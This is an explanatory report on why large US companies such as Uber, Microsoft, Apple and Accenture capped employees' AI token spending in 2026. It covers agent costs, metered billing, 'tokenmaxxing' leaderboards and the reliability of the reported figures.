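# Why large US companies limited employees' use of AI tools in 2026

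## Tokens, AI agents and the May 2026 reports

In 2026 a number of large US companies began to limit how much their employees could spend on AI. Several had urged the same employees to use it more in the preceding months. Some set a monthly or daily spending cap, some made a cheaper AI model the default, and some withdrew particular tools. The usual reason was cost, because companies increasingly paid for AI by the amount of text it processed, and that amount grew much faster than they had budgeted for.

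The subject reached a wide public in late May, when The Wall Street Journal reported that companies across industries had started to ration AI. According to *Enterprise AI spending hits a wall*, a summary of the report by the business-media company MarketScale, some firms had used up a year's AI budget in three months, and others had seen their monthly bills double or triple. They were also steering staff towards cheaper tools and building systems to track what the spending returned. The Journal named top technical executives at Uber, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and DoorDash. Some had restricted tools for part of their workforce, while others had only spoken publicly about the need for measurable gains, so being named does not prove that a company had set a limit. MarketScale's account does not name any company that had paused its AI experiments.

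Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America*, published on 28 May, covered the same subject using separate interviews. One chief technology officer told Axios that employees were using AI models to check the weather. The article also repeated a report from The Verge that Microsoft had cancelled most of its licences for Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, partly because of costs. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after setting no limits on employees' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Other articles soon repeated the figure, including Landymore's (2026) *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* and Zhao's (赵) *企业AI账单失控* ("Corporate AI bills out of control"), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The figure deserves little weight because it appears to rest on one unnamed consultant's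 account of one unnamed client.

### Tokens and context

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens come to roughly 750,000 words, according to *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Vendors usually charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. In April, the least expensive version of Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's more capable models, cost $5 per million tokens, according to Fortune (2026).

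Most of the input is text the user never typed. The context of a request is everything the software sends to the model along with it, including standing instructions, the conversation so far, any files, and the results of other programs. A model does not by itself retain the previous request, so the software sends the context again each time. The customer pays for it again too, usually at a reduced rate if the vendor has kept a processed copy (prompt caching). A ten-word question at the end of a long conversation can therefore use thousands of tokens.

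### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot answers a question and then waits for the person to type again, so human reading speed keeps the bill down. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, calling a model and other software repeatedly. For example, a programmer might type one sentence asking an agent to fix a fault in a program. The agent sends the model the request and a list of files, and the model replies with an instruction to open one of them. The agent opens the file, adds its contents to the context and calls the model again. The model proposes a change, and the agent runs the tests. If the tests fail, the agent adds the error messages to the context and calls the model again.

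The arithmetic is worth doing once, with invented but plausible numbers. If the context starts at *c* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then *n* steps require

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens in all. With a starting context of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 more at each step and 20 steps, the total is 580,000 tokens, or about $2.90 at $5 per million. A chatbot question with 500 tokens of context would cost a quarter of a cent. Doubling the task to 40 steps brings the total to 1.96 million tokens, more than three times as many, because the later steps carry all the text that the earlier ones piled up. Prompt caching cuts the cost of that repetition a good deal, and errors with it are expensive. The founder of an infrastructure company told Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, about an employee who ran up around $10,000 in a week through a caching mistake.

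Zhang (张) writes in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* ("From the token race to token saving"), another Wallstreetcn article, that a user sends a chatbot single instructions by hand, whereas an agent calls the model repeatedly during one task. This is the main reason bills could rise while the price of a token fell.

Programmers were the heaviest early users. Claude Code, Cursor (a code editor built around AI) and GitHub Copilot (from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub) all began as or became coding agents, which the human-resources publication People Matters describes as systems that can write, review and modify software. Several of the limits that became public in May and June applied to these products. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Uber's cap applies only to agentic coding software (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026), so an employee who reached it could still ask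 a chatbot questions.

### Flat subscriptions and metered billing

How much an agent costs an employer depends on the contract. Under a flat subscription, the company pays a fixed monthly price per user. Under metered billing, the charge rises with the number of tokens used. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot a few questions a day for one month and uses tokens worth $20 at the vendor's prices. In another month, the same employee has coding agents running for much of the working day and uses tokens worth $1,000.

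| The employee's month | Value of tokens used | Cost under a $100 flat subscription | Cost under metered billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light use | $20 | $100 | $20 |
| Heavy use | $1,000 | $100 | $1,000 |

The heavy month is close to a real case, though the light one is invented. In June, the software developer Simon Willison calculated that each month he used about $1,000 worth of tokens from Anthropic and about the same from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and paid each company $100. Willison (2026) attributed the difference to subsidised plans for individuals, which companies as large as Uber can no longer buy.

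Metered pricing moves the risk of heavy use from the vendor to the customer. For 5,000 employees like the one in the table, the flat subscription costs $500,000 a month, while the metered bill could range from $100,000 to $5 million. Vendors had good reason to prefer metering once agents arrived. In April Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw, an outside agent program, under its subscriptions. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, as saying that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Some products combine a flat price with metering. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, requires a licence starting at $30 a month and adds a charge for use, according to Zhang.

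Many companies had not noticed the risk. Zhao writes that vendors had long charged business customers by use, but most employees used AI through fixed-price subscriptions or trial projects with capped costs, so few people saw how much the tokens cost. Then businesses rolled the tools out company-wide. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told the Associated Press that token costs at many of the large businesses Bain advises had been doubling "almost every other month". Wang gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers spending $200 per developer per month, or $4 million a month. Two more doublings would raise that to $16 million a month, probably within the same budget year.

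Differences in spending between users were just as much of a problem for budgeting. In April, Orosz interviewed people at 15 companies, all of them anonymous. A finance company with about 2,000 staff had planned a limit of $100 per user, which people used up in three to five working days. At a financial-technology company with about 5,000 staff, some developers were spending $500 a day on Claude Code. A games studio of the same size had not introduced Claude Code because managers thought $200 per developer per month was too much. At a start-up with seven developers, the monthly cost per developer rose from about $200 to about $3,000 in six months. Fifteen anonymous accounts cannot establish an average, but they show why a single figure per person was a poor guide for budgeting.

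### Tokenmaxxing

Employers had also encouraged the growth in use. By the spring of 2026 the technology industry had a half-joking word, "tokenmaxxing", for using as many tokens as possible or rewarding staff who did. In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, imagined every engineer having an annual token budget worth about half of base pay. Days later, Fortune reported, he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 of tokens. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May that he was excited to see what "tokenmaxxing startups" would do. Both men had a commercial interest in heavier use, since Nvidia sells the chips that produce tokens and OpenAI sells the tokens.

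The financial-technology firm in Orosz's interviews had added a section on AI to its performance reviews and rated developers on how well they used it. One engineer gave this as another reason why everybody used it as much as they could. A column in The New York Times (2026) quoted the view that avoiding heavy AI use in large technology companies was becoming "a career risk", whatever the quality of the output. Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had leaderboards that ranked employees by tokens used. OpenAI's top user consumed 210 billion tokens, or nearly 160 billion words, in one week in March, which was possible only with automated processes. Such rankings measure spending, and some people treated them as a game. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the leaderboard. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Dave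 Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, had since asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

Managers had therefore asked for some of the use they later wanted to cut, but this does not mean that most of it was waste. About half of the people Orosz interviewed said their companies had decided to let spending rise and start measuring the results. Most of those companies had considered curbs and rejected them. They argued that nobody yet knew how the best tools affected productivity, so cutting costs first would optimise the wrong thing. A manager at a healthcare company wanted developers to spend more, because the same team was handling more than ten times the previous year's traffic. In June, the software company Databricks still did not cap its engineers' AI budgets.

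### From April to November 2026

In April The Information, a technology news site, reported that Uber had already used up its AI budget for the year, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Caps AI Coding Costs After Exhausting Annual Budget*. Orosz published the interviews on 23 April. The Financial Times story about Amazon followed on 12 May, and the Journal and Axios articles came at the end of that month. Bloomberg reported a limit at Walmart on 1 June and Uber's cap the next day. By 17 June *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) had added Meta and AT&T to the list. In August Uber's chief technology officer spoke of the approaching end of the "so-called tokenmaxxing era", according to *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). In mid-October *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude* (Hale, 2026) described a monthly allowance at the consulting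 firm, which denied that the allowance was a strict limit. On 5 November *Apple tightens the purse strings on employee AI use* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Apple had cut some engineers' daily budgets from $300 to $200 in October and was considering deeper cuts.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of the coverage repeats a few original reports. Zhang credits The Information for the news about AT&T and Meta, Bloomberg for Uber and Walmart, and the Financial Times for Amazon, and Landymore's article of 15 June draws on The Economist, The New York Times and the news site TechCrunch. Ten articles about Uber's cap are therefore one piece of evidence, though a good one, because the company confirmed the figure. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* uses leaked chats, emails and dashboards from half a dozen companies, including Atlassian, Adobe and Amazon. Such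 documents can show what managers told their staff, but may not show how strictly anyone applied the rules. Accenture's leaked memo let employees charge use above $29 to a project budget, with authorisation, as Waterschoot (2026) pointed out in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, and a headline about a $29 limit omits most of that. Price lists and token counts can explain how a bill grows but don't prove that a particular company's bill grew that way. Surveys and payment data cover many more firms in less detail. In McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, 93 percent of respondents reported exceeding their AI budgets, which suggests that overruns are common but doesn't show whether the money was well spent. Judging that requires studies of what employees produced with the tools, and only cost measurements from before and after a change can show whether a cap or a cheaper model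 saved money.

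## Uber's own statements about its budget

The ride-hailing and delivery company Uber is the best-documented case because its executives discussed the overspending publicly several times between April and August 2026. They made some of these comments in remarks to investors, which companies usually prepare carefully. However, Uber does not appear to have disclosed the size of the budget, and many of the reported dollar figures came from other people.

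### The rollout of Claude Code

Uber set its 2026 budgets in November 2025 and gave its engineers Claude Code in December. *What will the Staff Engineer role look like in 2027 and beyond?* (Orosz, 2026), published on 12 March, gives figures that Uber's developer-platform team sent to Orosz. They show that 32 percent of developers used Claude Code in December and 63 percent in February. They also show that 84 percent were "agentic coding users", meaning people who ran an agent from the command line or used the agent in their code editor more than its autocomplete. That measure covers any tool, so it could include a developer who worked only in Cursor. A common account combines the two measures and says that use rose from 32 percent of engineers to 84 percent by March. Futuriom's *Uber Streamlines Backend Services But Pays a Price* (2026) gives those figures, and Quartz (2026), citing Forbes,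 applies the 84 percent to Claude Code itself.

Claude Code's share of developers roughly doubled in about three months. In May, Uber's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) reported that 95 percent of engineers used AI coding tools at least monthly. None of these percentages measures token use. An engineer who asks one question a month counts as much towards the 95 percent as one who runs agents all day.

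In April, The Information named Uber as one of several companies that said they had urged staff to use AI as much as possible and ranked software engineers on internal leaderboards. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) describes a leaderboard that ranked teams, so it is unclear whether Uber ranked individual engineers, teams or both. It is also hard to tell how much the ranking mattered. *How Uber Engineers Use AI Agents* (Brezak Brkan) reports that Anshu Chadha, a director of engineering at Uber, told a software conference that sharing examples of colleagues' good results had been the most successful way to spread the tools.

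Chadha also said that Uber's AI costs had risen at least sixfold since 2024 and that "the cost of AI is too high". *Inside the Software Factory* (2026), by the software vendor Port, dates the rise to March 2026. At least some of Uber's engineering managers therefore knew about the cost problem before the press did.

### The April admission

Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, had given The Information an interview by 17 April, when Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026) quoted it. Naga said he had to start planning over because the budget he had expected to need was "blown away already". He did not specify which budget in that sentence. The phrase "full year AI budget" is the reporter's, who wrote that surging use of AI coding tools, particularly Claude Code, had exhausted it.

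Later articles gave the budget different names. Futuriom called it the AI coding budget, and Tech Brew's *Uber’s tokenmaxxing reality check* called it the token budget. Quartz reported that Uber had exhausted its Claude Code budget, but the summary above the article referred to its AI budget. Angelo used "AI budget" in the headline and "AI coding tools budget" in the text. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) begins by describing Uber as "burning through its IT budget in the first quarter" and later refers to the 2026 AI budget. Because some articles use two names for the same budget, the differences probably reflect loose wording rather than separate information.

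The budget most likely covered the AI tools that Uber's own staff use, mostly for programming. It is less likely to have included the AI in Uber's products, such as the systems that set fares and match riders with drivers, but Uber's statements don't make this clear. "IT budget" is almost certainly wrong, because a company's IT budget normally includes computers, networks and ordinary business software, and nothing in Uber's results suggests that it had run out of money for those. "Claude Code budget" is probably too narrow, since staff also used Cursor widely.

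The date the budget ran out is uncertain by a few weeks. Many outlets wrote that the money lasted four months, which cannot be exact if Naga was already describing the overrun by 17 April. Axios dates it to the first quarter. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, loosely recalled that the interview in which Naga said this took place in the "middle of March or something". In early May an analyst told Uber's management that the company had reached its original full-year budget not long after the first quarter ended, and neither executive who answered disputed this. March or early April fits all of these accounts better than the end of April.

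### Estimates of the amount

The Chinese technology site Huxiu published one of the more explicit estimates on 11 May. Huxiu's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026) ("Big tech pushes programmers to compete on AI, burns a year's budget in four months and stuns the CTO") multiplied three numbers:

6,000 engineers × $1,000 per month × 4 months = $24 million

The headcount is approximate and the four months are rounded up. The $1,000 is an assumed middle value from a range of $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. The calculation also uses the same amount for every engineer in every month, although the share of developers using Claude Code was doubling at the time. The article's description then presents this estimate of spending as Uber's planned budget, "$24 million for the full year".

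The range of costs has the weakest support. The earliest traceable source is *Uber Torches Entire 2026 AI Budget on Claude Code in Four Months* (2026), a short item published on 17 April by Market Briefs, a finance newsletter. It says that engineers "reported" such costs but does not say to whom. Six days later, Joseph (2026) repeated the range in *Why Uber has Already Burned Through its AI Budget*, using almost the same words, including the remark that the tools had proved too successful to afford at scale. Some outlets have given the same range for Microsoft, which is another reason to doubt that it came from Uber's accounts.

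According to Quartz, Forbes reported that a typical engineer's bill was $150 to $250 a month and that only the heaviest users reached $500 to $2,000. If that is right, Huxiu's estimate applied a heavy user's rate to every engineer. The same formula gives $4.8 million at $200 a month, and $3.6 million to $48 million across the full range of published rates, from $150 to $2,000. That thirteenfold range makes the estimate of little use, and Quartz doesn't say where Forbes got its figures either.

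The estimates suggest that the sum was small beside Uber's other costs. Angelo puts its research and development spending from January to March 2026 at $951 million. At that rate, $24 million would be about 2 percent of four months' research spending. Several articles mentioned the AI overrun together with a 9 percent rise in Uber's research spending in 2025, and Huxiu called AI the biggest driver of that rise. But Uber's engineers got Claude Code only in December 2025. In its own account of the first quarter, Uber mentioned higher investment in technology staff as a cost but did not mention tokens.

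### What the finance chief and the chief operating officer said in May

Uber's finance side first explained the overrun in detail on 6 May, on Uber's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Balaji Krishnamurthy, the chief financial officer, said that when Uber set its 2026 budgets in November, "we underestimated the amount of impact the AI tools could have". He said that new models arrived in December and that Uber had since "re-upped" its investment, meaning that it responded to the overrun by allocating more money. Uber was trading the extra cost against headcount growth, and the prepared remarks said that AI was allowing it to hire more slowly than it had planned at the start of the year. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, argued that the trade would be well worth it if each person could get 20 to 100 percent more done.

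Simon Willison made a similar point from outside Uber. He found the overrun unsurprising because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents were about to become. Krishnamurthy's dates support him, since a forecast made in November could have used almost no data from the period when the share of developers using Claude Code rose from a third to nearly two thirds. But Chadha's sixfold increase was measured from 2024, so costs may already have been rising steeply when Uber drew up the budget, and a company that ranks its engineers by AI use has some reason to expect that use to grow. So although Uber could hardly have known the right number in November, it could have allowed for a much wider range of costs.

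Macdonald was more doubtful than Khosrowshahi in an interview on the podcast Rapid Response, released the weekend before 26 May. The transcript is in Masters of Scale's *Uber’s swerve on gas prices, hotels & a driverless future*. Discussing companies that boast about the share of their code that AI produces, he said that when you ask senior engineering leaders how many shelved projects went ahead because of it, "that link is not there yet". More might be getting shipped, he said, but it was "very hard to draw a line" from such a statistic to 25 percent more useful features for consumers. He said Uber would have to start weighing tokens against headcount, and that the tradeoff was harder to justify without that connection.

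Some coverage overstated Macdonald's remarks. The Information headlined its report "Uber COO Says AI Lacks ROI" (return on investment), and Quartz wrote that he had concluded that more tokens were not yielding a corresponding rise in features. He had described being unable to measure the return. He said that output might have risen and that the connection might become clearer over the coming quarters and years. The 25 percent figure also seems to have been an illustration, since he introduced it as the kind of thing one hears companies say.

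Chadha had already made the same point at the conference. He said that Uber tracked developer satisfaction, productivity and code output, and added, "These are activity metrics, not business outcomes." A company that cannot connect its AI use to results has little basis for judging whether a budget overrun was worthwhile. Khosrowshahi's argument for the spending depended on gains that his chief operating officer could not yet find in the product.

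### Shares of code credited to AI

In 2026, published figures for the share of Uber's code that came from AI ranged from under 10 percent to over 70 percent, mainly because they measured different things. This variation makes Macdonald's complaint about headline statistics easier to understand.

| Share | Date | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 percent | April | Code changes by Uber's internal agent, up from under 1 percent a few months earlier | Joseph |
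| More than 10 percent | May | Code that agents wrote autonomously | Uber |
| 31 percent | March | All code with AI as its author; Uber later said this was wrong | Orosz |
| 65 to 72 percent | March | AI-generated code within AI tools in code editors | Orosz |

The figures of around 10 percent are for work that an agent did by itself. An engineer sends a request to Uber's Minions system, which returns a finished pull request a few minutes later. Joseph reported that Uber's internal agent was writing about 1,800 code changes a week. People still check the result, and Khosrowshahi said on the earnings call that Uber reviews such code before accepting it. According to Port, Minions' share of the pull requests that reach production has continued to grow, from 11 percent in May to about 15 percent in October.

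The 31 percent figure should be dropped. Orosz published it in an article earlier in March and withdrew it two days later, after Uber's platform team told him that a bug in one of the tools had produced it. The uncorrected figure still circulates, for example in AI Productivity's *Inside Uber's AI Dev Stack*.

The 65 to 72 percent figure that replaced it covers only code from AI tools inside an editor. For command-line tools such as Claude Code, the platform team put the share at 100 percent, because the agent writes all the code. By April, Market Briefs and others were writing that about 70 percent of all code committed at Uber came from AI. The platform team had not reported that, though it may be close to the truth, since command-line work would raise the overall share and code written without AI tools would lower it.

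Naga gave another 70 percent figure in July, writing that agents accounted for more than 70 percent of pull requests, according to State of AI's *Uber's "Agentic Pods" Show What Happens When AI Moves Beyond Engineering* (2026). A pull request may change one line or several thousand, so this is not a share of code. The figure also includes work in which an engineer directed the agent step by step, so it is compatible with a figure of 10 or 15 percent for agents working alone. Because the two figures measure different things, they do not show a rise from 10 to 70 percent between May and July.

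### The $1,500 cap

On 2 June Bloomberg reported that Uber was limiting every employee to $1,500 of tokens a month on each AI coding tool. A spokesperson confirmed the limit and said that spending on one tool did not reduce the allowance for another. Uber had introduced the limits "in recent months", so they may already have been in force when Macdonald gave his interview. Employees could track their use on an internal dashboard and apply to exceed the limit in special cases, according to a Chinese column relaying Bloomberg's report, *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* ("A year's AI budget gone in four months: why can't even Uber afford tokens?") (江瀚视野, 2026).

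The limit was generous for most people. If Forbes's figure of $150 to $250 for a typical monthly bill is roughly right, an ordinary engineer could have used six times as many tokens without exceeding it. Willison, a heavy user by most standards, calculated that he would have about $500 a month to spare on each of two tools. The cap would have stopped people who ran several agents at once or gave them very large tasks. Quartz, citing Forbes, reported that Naga once spent $1,200 on tokens in a two-hour demonstration. A second such session in the same month would have put him well over the cap.

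The allowance also grew with the number of tools. An engineer with Claude Code and Cursor could spend $3,000 a month. Joseph had reported in April that Uber was preparing to test Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and adding it would have raised the allowance to $4,500. A separate limit for each tool makes more sense as protection against a runaway bill from a single product than as a way to control total spending.

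Willison called the cap "a rational policy response to over-spending" and used it to guess at what the tools were worth to Uber. An engineer using two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year without special permission, or about 11 percent of the $330,000 that the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi lists as the median for Uber's software engineers in the US. Actual spending of $200 a month would be under 1 percent of pay, so the 11 percent figure is a poor measure of the value Uber was getting from an average user.

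### The August statements

On 5 August, in Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Krishnamurthy told investors that the cost per token had fallen over several months while adoption kept rising, "allowing us to keep overall AI spend broadly stable". He credited better default settings, moving certain tasks to cheaper or open-weight models, and showing employees more clearly what they spent. Naga wrote on X the same day that costs had fallen as adoption rose, "Not because we've restricted access" but because Uber had treated efficiency as an engineering problem.

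The two statements differ slightly. Krishnamurthy said that the price of each token fell and the total held steady, whereas "the opposite" of rising costs suggests that the total fell. Rogelberg noted that Naga also did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than earlier in the year. On 27 August, Uday Kiran Medisetty, a senior Uber engineer, gave a fuller account in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026), writing that weekly requests to agents had grown 9.4 times since February and that total AI spending had "relatively stabilized since April". According to the description of the accompanying chart, costs rose overall between February and mid-August. Because the request and spending figures start from different months, they do not show that Uber got 9.4 times the use for the same money.

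April is also a peculiar baseline, since by then the year's budget had gone. Suppose the budget was *B* and lasted *m* months, and that monthly spending afterwards was no lower than the average in those months. Spending for the whole year would then be at least

*B* × 12/*m*

which is three times the original budget if the money lasted four months, and four times if it lasted three. The result assumes that "total AI spend" and the exhausted budget cover the same things, which Uber has not confirmed. Still, stable spending in this sense means that Uber stopped the growth, at a level several times higher than it had planned for. Nothing in the August statements suggests that it returned to the original plan.

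Naga's claim about access is harder to reconcile with the cap, but it can be literally true, because more employees were using the tools than before and a limit on each person's spending does not keep anyone out. The rules had also changed by late August. Medisetty described a system designed to "avoid imposing strict caps", in which one spending tier covers all the coding tools that an engineer works with directly, instead of a separate budget for each. Employees receive alerts at 50, 80 and 100 percent of their expected spending and need a manager's approval to move to a higher tier. That is less strict than a fixed cap, but it is still a restriction. The practical difference may be small, since the June version already allowed exceptions, and Medisetty does not give the dollar value of the tiers.

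The timing does not show whether the limits saved much. Spending levelled off in April, and by 2 June the cap had been in place for an unstated number of months, so the two may have begun together. Uber was also making engineering changes in that period, and Medisetty's figures for cost per request, which hold the AI model constant, support Naga's view that those changes mattered. The cap could also have held spending down, even if it affected few employees, if those few accounted for much of the spending. Medisetty does not say how many employees reached the limit or how many asked to exceed it.

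## Leaked memos from Microsoft, Meta, Apple and other companies

Uber was unusual in discussing its AI costs with investors. Most of what the public knows about limits at other companies comes from leaked emails or from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. These sources seldom include the company's total spending, so they don't reliably show how large the problem was or how many people the limit affected.

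### Microsoft's withdrawal of Claude Code

In December 2025 Microsoft gave thousands of engineers, product managers and designers access to Claude Code, even though its subsidiary GitHub sells a competing product. In May 2026 Tom Warren of The Verge reported that the Experiences and Devices division, which makes Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams and Surface, had to stop using Claude Code by 30 June. Its staff would move to GitHub Copilot CLI, a version of Copilot that, like Claude Code, runs from the command line.

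Some later accounts made the change sound broader. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Microsoft had begun cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences, but did not mention the division. The article's headline also includes the claim that AI costs more than human employees, but that claim is based on a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at the chipmaker Nvidia, about his own team rather than Microsoft's costs.

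Rajesh Jha, the executive in charge of the division, gave The Verge a reason unrelated to money. In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*, he said that Microsoft had offered both tools to compare them in real work, and that Copilot CLI was "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub". This is plausible, since Warren reported that Claude Code's popularity had undermined the newer Copilot CLI, and a software company has an obvious reason to step in when its own engineers prefer a competitor's product.

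The evidence that cost drove the decision is circumstantial. Microsoft's financial year ended on 30 June, so the deadline kept the licences out of the next year's budget. TNW's *Microsoft’s quiet Claude Code retreat and the real cost of enterprise AI* argues that Microsoft could have given Jha's reason at any time in the previous six months, and that what had changed was the bill, but it gives no figure for that bill. A trial comparing two tools also has to end at some point, and the end of a financial year is a convenient date for ending almost any contract. Engineers could still choose Anthropic's models inside Copilot CLI, so the move did not eliminate the cost of Claude tokens, although it may have changed what Microsoft paid for them.

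The evidence does not show how much cost influenced the decision, but later events make it more likely that cost played some part. If Microsoft had worried only about a competitor, moving its engineers to Copilot would have solved the problem, but by August it was trying to control their spending on Copilot too. Token costs therefore concerned the company in the summer, though it could have made its decision in May for other reasons.

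### Microsoft's August guidance

In early August, Jay Parikh, the executive vice-president who runs Microsoft's CoreAI division, told employees in an email that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for". An employee leaked the email to 404 Media, which reported it in *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. Parikh made GPT-5.6, a cheaper OpenAI model, the default for internal use. According to TechRadar's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*, the email also linked to guidelines under which each division had an "AI token budget target" from July and employees could track their own spending.

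TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* calls these targets caps, which is probably too strong. Microsoft wrote in the guidelines that it was not sharing a target value "at this time", and Ynetnews' *$28,000 per employee in 28 days* notes that the company is not known to have set a hard ceiling for individual engineers. Engineers who did not know the target could not tell whether a day's work put it at risk, so any pressure to spend less would have had to come from managers. Parikh wrote that Microsoft was "not optimizing for fewer tokens" and wanted more impact from each one.

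The employee who leaked the email called the budgets "the ultimate admission" that Microsoft could not afford to let its staff use its own AI products without limits. Microsoft had just reported another strong quarter, so it could presumably have paid. The email is better evidence that executives doubted they were getting enough for the money. Microsoft declined to comment on the email for ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’*.

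According to the guidelines, many engineers' spending ranges from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand a month. More detailed figures come from an unofficial spreadsheet in which Microsoft employees voluntarily share their pay. In 2026 it gained a column for AI spending over 28 days, and Business Insider reported on the entries in August. According to TNW's *Microsoft staff are burning a median $300 a month on AI* (2026), the median was about $300 and the highest entry was $28,000. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* adds that nearly 600 US employees had contributed to the spreadsheet, and about 350 of them had filled in the AI column. Medians ranged from $134 in Customer and Partner Solutions, which also had the $28,000 entry, to $975 in CoreAI. The highest entries in CoreAI, Cloud and AI, and Security were $16,000, $15,000 and $10,000.

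Those 350 people are about 0.16 percent of Microsoft's 223,000 employees, and they chose to take part. TNW acknowledges this but still writes that "the median Microsoft employee" spends ten times the price of a $30 Copilot licence, which the spreadsheet cannot show. The sample could overstate or understate spending, since heavy users may like to post a large number or prefer to hide it. The $28,000 could be a typing error. If it is correct, that one entry adds $80 to the group's average, so the median describes ordinary use fairly well but is a poor guide to the total bill.

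Parikh's email went out weeks before the $28,000 figure became public, and the published parts of it do not mention any individual, although TechRadar's headline implies that the $28,000 prompted the crackdown. In the spreadsheet, the median for Experiences and Devices, the division that lost Claude Code, was $250. If those entries date from July or August, its staff were still running up sizeable AI costs after the move to Copilot. Without a figure from before the move, it is impossible to say whether Microsoft saved anything.

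### Limits at other companies

404 Media, Bloomberg and The Information broke most of the other stories, but a few cases reached the public in other ways. AInauten's *Atlassian tightens tracking of staff AI use* summarises a newspaper report that the software company had given each employee an AI "wallet" with a monthly cap. In July, PYMNTS's *Tesla Pumps Brakes on In-House AI Usage* (2026) relayed a report that Tesla was about to impose a weekly limit. In the most recent case, on 29 November, Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) described new monthly budgets at the business-software company.

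| Company | Date in 2026 | Measure | How it became known, and any response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | April | Employee leaderboard taken down | Engineers and The Information; Orosz confirmed the removal |
| Meta | June | Curbs on staff spending on Anthropic's and other AI tools | The Information |
| Amazon | Late May | Leaderboard closed | Internal announcement and employees' accounts; a spokesperson confirmed the closure |
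| Walmart | 1 June | Cap on tokens for an in-house agent | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg; the technology chief later discussed the surge in use |
| AT&T | June | Some employees' access to GitHub Copilot limited | The Information |
| Citi | 24 June | Three costly models switched off | Leaked email, through 404 Media |
| Adobe | By early July | End of unlimited access to Claude | Leaked material, through 404 Media |
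| Atlassian | First reported before July | Up to $2,000 a month per employee | Newspaper report |
| Tesla | July | $200 a week per employee | Press report |
| Accenture | October | $29 a month for Claude from central funds, the rest from project budgets | Leaked memo, through 404 Media; the company denied setting a firm limit |
| Apple | October | Daily limit for some engineers cut from $300 to $200 | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg |
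| Salesforce | November | $100 to $1,000 a month by role, for sales, customer-success and services staff | Internal memo |

Tesla's limit of $200 a week is about $870 a month. An Apple engineer who used the full $200 a day for 21 working days would spend $4,200 a month, nearly three times what Uber allows on one tool. Those Apple engineers still had one of the highest known limits at any company after the cut, which made headlines as a sign of austerity.

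Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's story, says that Apple might cut some engineering teams' AI budgets to $100 a day. Some teams already had only $25, and the company was encouraging staff to use cheaper models or AI that runs on their own devices, according to Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026). Levytam's *Apple Cuts Employee AI Budgets, With Further Reductions Planned* (2026) adds that heavier users could get exceptions. Unlike a monthly limit, a daily limit stops a runaway agent within hours, but it also prevents an engineer from saving up several quiet days' allowance for one large job.

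Walmart's case has better support than most because an executive spoke on the record. *Companies Dial Back AI Use After Earlier Push to Experiment*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Transport Topics, cites sources who said the retailer had capped use of an in-house agent that helps with workplace tasks. Suresh Kumar, Walmart's global chief technology officer, then said in the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’* that use of Code Puppy, the company's own programming tool, had "really skyrocketed" and that this was a chance to "take a step back". It is unclear whether Code Puppy is the agent that Walmart capped.

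Accenture's memo moved spending above $29 a month to project budgets. Before the change, one consultant who was building an AI system for several clients reported using $500 to $1,000 a month on Claude Code, according to Waterschoot, who also reported that one employee lost access entirely. Accenture told Forbes that the $29 figure "was used to demonstrate one part of the funding approach". Both accounts could be true, because a consultant with a willing project manager might notice little change, while someone between projects would have almost nothing to spend on an agent. The memo also warned that a licence did not guarantee continued access to Claude.

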